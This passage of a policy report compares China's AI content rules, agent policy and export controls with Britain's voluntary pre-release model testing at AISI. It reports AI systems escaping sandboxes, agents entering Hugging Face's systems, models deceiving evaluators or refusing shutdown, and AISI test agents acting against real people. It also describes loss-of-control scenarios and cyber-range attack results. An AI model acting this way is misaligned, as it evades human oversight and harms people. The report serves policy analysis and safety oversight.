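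The clearest case against a provider followed on 28 April, when the CAC announced sanctions over three ByteDance products that had not labelled AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying (sold abroad as CapCut), the virtual-character app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the generation platform Jimeng (Dreamina). The CAC summoned the operators, warned them, ordered corrections and penalised the people responsible. It gave no details of the penalties, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*.

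Other actions targeted the people who post content. In May, MLex reported penalties against more than 98,000 accounts for missing AI labels, missing sources and fiction presented as fact. Yicai Global (2026) reported that the CAC had taken down more than 520,000 short videos since January in a related drive on labels, and that regulators had made 12 large platforms test and improve their labelling tools in March.

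By September, the wider campaign against AI misuse had led to the removal of more than 5.61 million items and action against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The operators of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output. Published examples of violations included face-swapping and voice-cloning accounts, and sites whose AI agents produced sexually explicit dialogue or other content harmful to minors. None of these reports mentions a model penalised for a dangerous capability.

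Rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached. 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, consider the rules the latest part of a regulatory system that is now largely in place. The earlier Interim Measures require providers to guard against over-reliance and addiction among minors, and the 2025 standard requires that guardians be able to limit how long children use a service.

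### Censorship, or a testing system that could do more

Critics have good reason to call this censorship labelled as safety. The most closely specified tests concern opinions and facts that the state wants to control, and no pass mark depends on a model's ability to cause physical damage. A model also can't pass by refusing every question, because there are some it must answer. CSET points out that the idea of safety in a related draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, includes censoring criticism of the Party's rule.

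The "safety" label is partly a matter of translation, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The drafters used "security" in their English title, while CSET chose "safety" because the text mostly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. It is also unfair to treat all 31 risks as political, since CSET notes that several, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data, are widely recognised abroad. But the risks still mostly concern a system's output, so the tests are content control under this reference's definition, even where a liberal democracy might adopt the same content rule.

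The case for the system's wider value rests on what companies and officials have had to build:

- Providers keep question sets and update them every month.
- They employ people to monitor the service, in numbers that match its size.
- They need a procedure for assessing the model again after important updates.
- Officials already test models themselves and can withhold a filing number.
- App stores help enforce the filing. Apple added a page for generative AI compliance declarations in China in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

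TC260 could add a risk called "help with mass-casualty weapons", with its own questions and pass mark, and the CAC could start asking for the results. This would probably not need a new law, because the Interim Measures leave the content of the assessment to other provisions. China already makes companies wait for official tests, which governments usually find hard to do.

Less of the existing testing would carry over to dangerous capabilities than this suggests. A content reviewer can recognise a forbidden slogan, but only a specialist can tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Testing for cyberattack capabilities would be easier, since the national computer emergency response team already helps write the standards. The pass marks would also need to be set differently. If a chatbot gives a poor answer about history one time in ten, its provider can filter or correct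 it, but if it gives a working weapon recipe that often, a malicious user can get one by asking repeatedly.

New questions would also come too late for some of the worst risks, since companies can train and test models internally without filing. Officials with limited staff also have to choose what to look for. If their superiors punish them for a chatbot that insults the leadership but not for one that can give dangerous information about chemistry, they will spend their time testing for insults.

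The argument that China can reuse its existing capacity therefore seems right about the power to delay a release but much weaker about the tests. China could introduce better tests faster than most countries could create a similar power to delay releases, and its laboratories might be able to supply those tests. But so far, the 2025 standard has kept the 31 content risks from the 2024 document and dropped the sentence on weapons and malware.

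## Chinese rules on loss of control and dangerous capabilities

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers missing from TC260's chatbot tests. Since TC260 released the first version in September 2024, Chinese authorities have amended a statute, issued a policy on AI agents, started work on a mandatory standard for agents and proposed export controls on large models. Only some of these measures are legally binding.

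| Instrument | Binding? | On whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | No | Nobody; it advises developers, operators and users | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | Yes | The AI article addresses the state | None for the AI article |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidance | Developers of agents | None reported |
| National standard on agent safety | Not yet; mandatory once in force | Probably companies that supply agents | Would come from other laws |
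| Export registration, since 16 October 2026 | Yes | Exporters of listed technologies | The ministry's explanation names none |
| Export restrictions on large models | Not yet; a draft | Exporters | Refusal of a licence, and penalties under trade law |

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024. The introduction gives its purpose as promoting consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others, which falls well short of giving orders. The framework also contained China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a document of this kind, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 thought it possible that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and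 seek power, and so compete with humans for control. It published this scenario 22 months before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a change from a fixed list of risks to managing risks throughout a system's life. The loss-of-control scenario now began with a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and TC260 added a principle of trusted application and preventing loss of control. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that the framework is not a binding regulatory document, but considers it informative because the CAC guided the work and the framework could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

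TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which reproduces the CAC's notice. The CAC hosts the full text in Chinese and English. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns their ability to foresee and control it.

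The new version includes safety guidelines for the research and development of models, which the Interim Measures exempt. It also has appendices on grading risks and on managing agents. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews compares the appendix on agents to personnel management. The operator gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human approves high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and shuts down any processes left running. The commentary also says that TC260 discusses real cases of models that deceived evaluators or refused to shut down.

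These measures are suited to stopping an agent from leaving its test environment, unlike a test on forbidden slogans. But a company can ignore all of them without breaking any rule. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, although it treats preventing risk as the starting point of its work. It takes a very broad view of safety. According to OhmyNews, the risks include threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies.

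### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions, amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and added Article 20, the law's first article on AI. Under it, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision.

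Article 20 assigns all of these tasks to the state, so developers cannot breach it or be fined under it. The amendment did raise the fines for ordinary cybersecurity failures, to as much as 10 million yuan if, for example, critical infrastructure loses its main functions. AI companies that run networks have the same security duties as other network operators. Those duties could matter after an intrusion, but they do not require a company to find out what its model is capable of. Article 20 may be most useful to officials, because it gives them a statutory basis for measures on the "safety supervision" of AI.

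### AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Suppose Harbour, the invented travel app, adds a trip-booking agent that begins sending customers' passport numbers to an unknown website. The company would have to notice the transfers, step in while the agent was still working, cut off its access and repair the damage.

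The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data), manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. It says users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. These provisions are closer to the severe harms of advanced AI than anything in the chatbot tests. But a duty to improve an ability is hard to enforce without a required level, and neither Outlook India nor The Straits Times mentions a penalty.

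The planned standard should be firmer because it will be mandatory. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China approved 29 projects for mandatory national standards, listing "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" first. The other 28 concern products such as woodworking machines, heated tobacco and electric wheelchairs. The notice, Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), puts the CAC's office in charge of the agent standard and assigns the work to TC260. The drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. They have 18 months, the longest schedule of the 29, so the text is due around the end of December 2027.

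By early December 2026 the drafters had used a little over five of those months. They still have to consult on the text and put it through technical review. Once a mandatory standard is in force, Chinese law forbids companies from supplying products or services that fail it. This ban does not apply to recommended standards like the one for chatbots.

The standard's scope will depend largely on how the word "application" in its title is interpreted. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September 2026 that frontier models called for particular vigilance because they might bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real production systems. This describes what happened during testing in the summer. If the standard covers only agents that companies supply to customers, it will not apply to such behaviour during testing.

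### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 in AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

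The item on frontier models would require a licence to export a large model's core technology. This includes the weights (the trained parameters), important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training and use. The item applies if a model meets any one of three criteria, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

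- at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- "global leading" capability, meaning a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Under the Chinese draft, unlike South Korean law, training compute alone is enough to bring a model under the rules. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the research group Epoch AI estimated the largest training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25. Training compute for frontier systems usually doubles every six months. At that rate, the largest Chinese runs would grow fivefold and reach the threshold in about 14 months, though China's chip shortage might make this take longer.

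The parameter criterion already applies to four Chinese models: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last of these shows why the two criteria give such different results. By the usual convention, its name means that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active on any one token. If its developer, Alibaba, trained it on 40 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the formula used above for the Korean threshold gives

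6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25,

less than a quarter of the compute threshold. To reach 10^26, Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens. Chinese developers favour this design because it saves computation, so a threshold based on compute alone would miss most of their best models. More models will probably pass the parameter threshold soon. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

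The controls would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and require a licence for exports of models trained on "important data". The licence requirement has exceptions, such as for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited items include AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents for use in such settings. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence instead of being banned, because defenders use it too.

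### The registration duty already in force

The ministries did not wait for the final catalogue before asking for information. Since 16 October, anyone who exports a technology on the proposed list has had to register the export with the Ministry of Commerce first, even if it had already begun. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives the four cases that require registration:

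- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing it for use abroad;
- a change that puts a foreign party in ownership or control of it;
- any other case that the ministry specifies.

The exporter names the parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price, and must judge for itself whether the technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such an interim duty. ChinaTalk also links the case of foreign control to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

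The Commerce Ministry said in its published answers on the announcement that the purpose of registration is to learn about demand for exports and prevent potential risks. The ministry cites the Foreign Trade Law as its authority but names no penalty for failing to register. The duty does not require a test of what a model can do. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered quickly, which suggests that large developers take the duty seriously.

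### Safety regulation or a protected technology?

The ministry's first stated reason for the AI controls is safety. It says that non-state actors or malicious entities could attack critical infrastructure with AI that writes and mutates malicious code. It says the controls will keep AI under human control, and it also mentions preventing technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly.

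This explanation is convincing for the items on malicious code. They name a severe harm, and stopping a dangerous tool from crossing a border is a recognised way to limit that harm. The explanation is much less convincing for the frontier model item, because the planned treatment of a model that meets the criteria depends on how the model reaches people abroad.

| Route abroad | Planned treatment |
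|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it locally abroad in other cases | Licence |
| Weights or methods are already public | Outside the controls |

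The ministry wants to approve open-weight releases almost as soon as a company reports them, and to examine private transfers to foreign customers more closely. These priorities make sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from quietly acquiring valuable technology. A regulator worried about misuse or loss of control would look hardest at published weights, because nobody can recall them and the thousands of people who download them may well be harder to trace than a foreign customer.

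A model can meet the top-ten criterion through its overall performance, number of users, training efficiency or safety performance. A Chinese model could therefore need an export licence because it ranked among the world's top ten for safety.

The catalogue's history also counts against the safety explanation. ChinaTalk says the catalogue has recently listed technologies in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage, such as rare earths and battery materials. CSET, in a note to its translation of the two ministries' *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the addition of battery technologies that July as a sign that China believes it leads the world in them. Akin adds that the catalogue is separate from China's regime for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*,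 welcomes the list as protection for strategic assets now that China has technologies that others want.

ChinaTalk says the frontier model item mainly protects intellectual property, while the items on cyber capabilities and training data mainly protect the state. It warns that Xi Jinping does not separate the two aims, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is related to national security. Chinese officials may believe that the controls serve both. But the restriction applies only to exports. If a company in Hangzhou trained a model with 10^27 operations, used it internally and offered it throughout China, Announcement No. 48 would not require it to assess the risks. The frontier model item is mostly industrial policy, though a licensing office that learns who holds the largest models could later help a safety regulator.

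### The general AI law

A general AI law could put duties on developers before any public launch or export. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times, which gives no date for a bill. This is a weaker commitment than the 2023 and 2024 plans, because research comes before a draft.

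In the meantime the authorities regulate through measures, policies and standards, which they can revise every year or so. But the Interim Measures still exempt research and internal use, and a policy or recommended standard gives officials little power over a company that relies on that exemption.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". But when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower frontier development in September, the Chinese government did not join them. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

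State media were harsher. China Daily called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global. The Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook". The newspapers had some reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown agreed among those in the lead would preserve their lead unless it came with guarantees for everyone else.

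Guo was more conciliatory the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He cited version 3.0 of the framework as evidence of China's efforts and said the United Nations should play the main role. He did not offer to slow Chinese development. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that both countries should slow down and that their companies and researchers need direct channels to share safety information.

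Some officials also put other risks first. State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six risks of AI in an article that month. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives the first as threats to political security, starting with political rumours, and the others as more powerful cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not on the list.

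### Does this amount to a regime for severe risks?

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. He says the planned agent standard would be the first of its kind. CNA describes an emerging regime of duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The sequence of events supports this view, since TC260 wrote down a scenario in 2024 and a principle in 2025, and by mid-2026 China had a policy on agents and a timetable for a mandatory standard.

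None of the Chinese instruments in force yet requires a company to test whether its model can help build a weapon, break into a network or evade its operators, or to show the results to an authority. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require them.

Advice can have more influence in China than its legal status suggests, because a company that needs a filing number from the CAC has good reason to follow a framework that the CAC guided. There is little sign so far that the CAC uses this leverage against dangerous capabilities, and the published penalties concern content and labels. The Carnegie Endowment expected the framework to preview binding standards. The agent standard fits that expectation, but TC260 removed the passage on malware and weapons from its chatbot standard after publishing the framework.

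The sceptics are right about present duties, and Tse's case is mainly a forecast. The forecast is reasonable because the agent standard has a deadline and named drafters, and will have legal force once it is finished. Whether the standard becomes a rule about severe harm will depend on whether the drafters set tests for escape and attack, and whether those tests apply to models still in the laboratory.

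## Britain's voluntary model testing and the bill meant to put it in law

AISI tests models, often before release, for the dangers that China's chatbot standard leaves out, such as help with weapons, hacking and evasion of human control. But no British law requires developers to take part.

This arrangement grew out of the Conservative government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, a policy statement without legal force. It left most problems with the use of AI to the existing regulators of particular markets, as Noone (2024) explains in *Labour unveils AI, cybersecurity goals in King's Speech*. For example, a financial regulator would deal with a bank's lending software, and a medicines regulator with a program that reads X-rays. No regulator was clearly responsible for a frontier model that was still being trained and tested, because it had no particular use yet.

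The government responded to that gap by studying the models. In April 2023 it announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and the leading AI companies promised it priority access to their systems. In November the Taskforce became AISI, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI is not a regulator, does not designate any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

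The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI now tests some of their models, but the companies still decide whether to submit them.

### How a test works

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. AISI's list of publications shows that it has since made further agreements with some of them, including a December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

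AISI lacks the capacity to test every model, so it picks those that seem most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging partly by training compute and by how accessible the model will be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). A wrong choice wastes some of AISI's time but creates no legal duty for anyone. AISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement by downloading it after publication. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

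The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how AISI prepares to test a model. Before receiving the model, staff write down the tests and scoring rules and draft the report, and research directors and outside advisers comment on all three. This saves time later and makes it harder to adjust a test to suit the results. AISI gives each company and each testing exercise its own code name, and restricts the details to people who need them.

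AISI then asks for both the version of the model that the company plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the release version refuses a request, testers learn only that its safeguards worked against that attempt. They use the helpful-only version to see what a user could get by defeating those safeguards. AISI also wants to switch other safeguards off and on, fine-tune the model, talk to the company's own testers, and see their results. It wants a guarantee that the company will not log AISI's questions.

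These are requests, so each company decides how much to grant, and some have granted a lot. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, and access to its internal safety monitoring models. Anthropic said it gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development.

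The tests cover chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. AISI begins with automated tests and tests further if the results are worrying or surprising. In 2024 it described three tiers of testing, which it was still piloting.

| Tier | What AISI does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
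| Standard | Manual attempts to bring out hidden abilities, with some probing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full probing by experts, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

If "several" means at least three, testing a model that needs all three tiers in turn would take five weeks or more. That is longer than the 30 days of access that President Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to give the US government. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but it would then have to show that the results also apply to the released model.

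The developer receives the findings, before release if there is time. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, national security partners and foreign counterparts also receive them. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. It publishes only some results, leaving out commercial secrets and information that could endanger national security.

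A developer that disagrees with AISI's findings can release the model anyway. AISI can argue its case, warn ministers or publish the findings, but it cannot order a delay. It also depends on the developer for access to the next model, which may make it more tactful than an inspector with legal powers. Developers still have reasons to listen, because they get expert testing and a bad result may become public. CyberScoop reports that the British and American testers found several attacks that got past Claude's protections.

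### Claude Mythos Preview and the harder test that followed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after the announcement.

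The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

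Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even at a rate of 30%, an attacker who could try five times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no defenders and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In another simulation, which included industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office systems and never finished.

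AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, in which it planted no route for an attack. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

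The models ran without their safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but nobody was responding to the attack. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

AISI published the result about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public was already using the model when it learned of the findings. The Prime Minister had seen them before publication. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

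### The interruption of September 2026

AISI depends heavily on American companies, which are subject to US government controls. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New Statesman (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond, and warned that Britain could lose systems its businesses and public services relied on. The US Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

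The June order concerned foreign users in general. AISI's difficulties in getting pre-release access to models became public in September, and the evidence for them varies by model.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have access before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Letter from AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | Letter from AISI's director |
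| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes | Statement by OpenAI |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for the restriction.

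Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which retells the Politico report. An unnamed US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

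If Politico was right, the September measure was a request, whereas the June measure was an order. It is unclear whether the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1 or came after it. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra are consistent with what the US official said, because American testers may have gone first.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Gemini is a Google model, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming it did not show that the disputed access had returned. OpenAI's later statement about GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of that, at least for OpenAI. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

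The interruption lasted about six weeks, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. In that time, companies launched at least two more groups of models, which AISI can no longer test before release. Access returned through diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and executives together. Asked whether access would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

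Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In the same article, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. The Labour government had planned a similar requirement two years earlier.

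### A bill without a published text

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. After Labour won, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 was more cautious. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models, who would have to meet certain requirements.

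The speech committed the government to looking for suitable legislation, but not to introducing a bill by any date. It set out more than 35 bills, but the government did not propose a specific AI law, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). Noone and others wrote of a bill at the time, but the briefing notes that accompanied the speech listed no AI bill and did not explain what the requirements would be.

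Most of what is known about the plan comes from Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election. In February 2024, while in opposition, he said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data. In November 2024, he told a Financial Times conference that legislation would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, operating at some distance from ministers. Other reports described this as putting AISI on a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would define its role.

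Press reports in 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, said the bill would impose a stronger duty, requiring companies to hand over large models for AISI to test. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions similar suggestions, made before the election that brought Labour to power, that developers of general-purpose AI might have to submit algorithms for a safety assessment.

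| Part of the plan | Who described it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for developers of the most powerful models | King's Speech, July 2024 | Yes |
| Duty to share test data | Kyle, February 2024 | Yes, but before he took office |
| Binding agreements and an arm's-length AISI | Kyle, November 2024 | Yes, as a plan |
| Duty to hand over models for testing | Unnamed Labour sources | No |
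| Size threshold, deadlines, penalties | Nobody | No |

A company that must share test data gives the government the results of the tests it chose to run, which is roughly what South Korea's ministry receives under Article 32. If the company must hand over the model instead, AISI can run its own tests, as Chinese officials do with the test accounts that chatbot providers must supply. Making the existing agreements binding might have created either duty, depending on what each agreement says about access.

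### What a legal duty would have added

Because the government never published a draft, any comparison has to rely on these reports.

| Question | Voluntary practice | Reported law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AISI gets a model? | The developer | Parliament, for the most powerful models |
| What does AISI receive? | Whatever the developer agrees to share | At least the model |
| What happens if the developer refuses? | Possibly bad publicity | A breach of the law, with an unknown penalty |
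| What happens if AISI finds a danger? | AISI advises and the developer decides | No reported power to stop a release |
| Who can change AISI's role? | Ministers | Parliament, if an act defines the role |

The bill's largest gain would have been to stop developers from refusing testing simply because they preferred to. The duty would also have covered developers that never signed an agreement. AISI can already examine these developers' open-weight models, but without their help it can test their closed models only after release and with safeguards on.

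A statute would probably also have made AISI's position more secure and its accountability clearer. DSIT's founding paper promised funding for the rest of the decade only if AISI could show that it still needed the money. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a House of Commons committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date when the committee's members were away. An act could require AISI to report to Parliament, though nobody has said that this bill would have done so.

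It is less clear that the law would have prevented the interruption. If the White House made only a request in September, a British legal duty might have outweighed it, since a company can decline a request more easily than it can break the law in a country where it sells its products. But Anthropic could not have obeyed both the US government's June order and a British duty to hand over Mythos 5, and it would presumably have obeyed its own government. Britain could then have fined the company or restricted its sales, but AISI would still not have had the model.

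A legal requirement could also make companies less cooperative. OpenAI says it shared prototypes and internal monitoring models, which is much more than a copy of a model, and a company that shares only because it must may provide no more than the law requires. This objection seems weaker after September, when AISI received nothing before the release of Mythos 5.1. An act could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

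A better objection is that AISI has had security problems of its own. During its cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI said on 1 October that it had improved the security of its tests but that some work remained. If the law forces a company to give AISI a version of its model without safeguards, it should also require AISI to meet a standard for containing that model.

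With these additions, the developer would still have decided when to release the model. No reported provision of the bill would have let AISI delay a launch, as the CAC can, even if a model failed a test on weapons or hacking.

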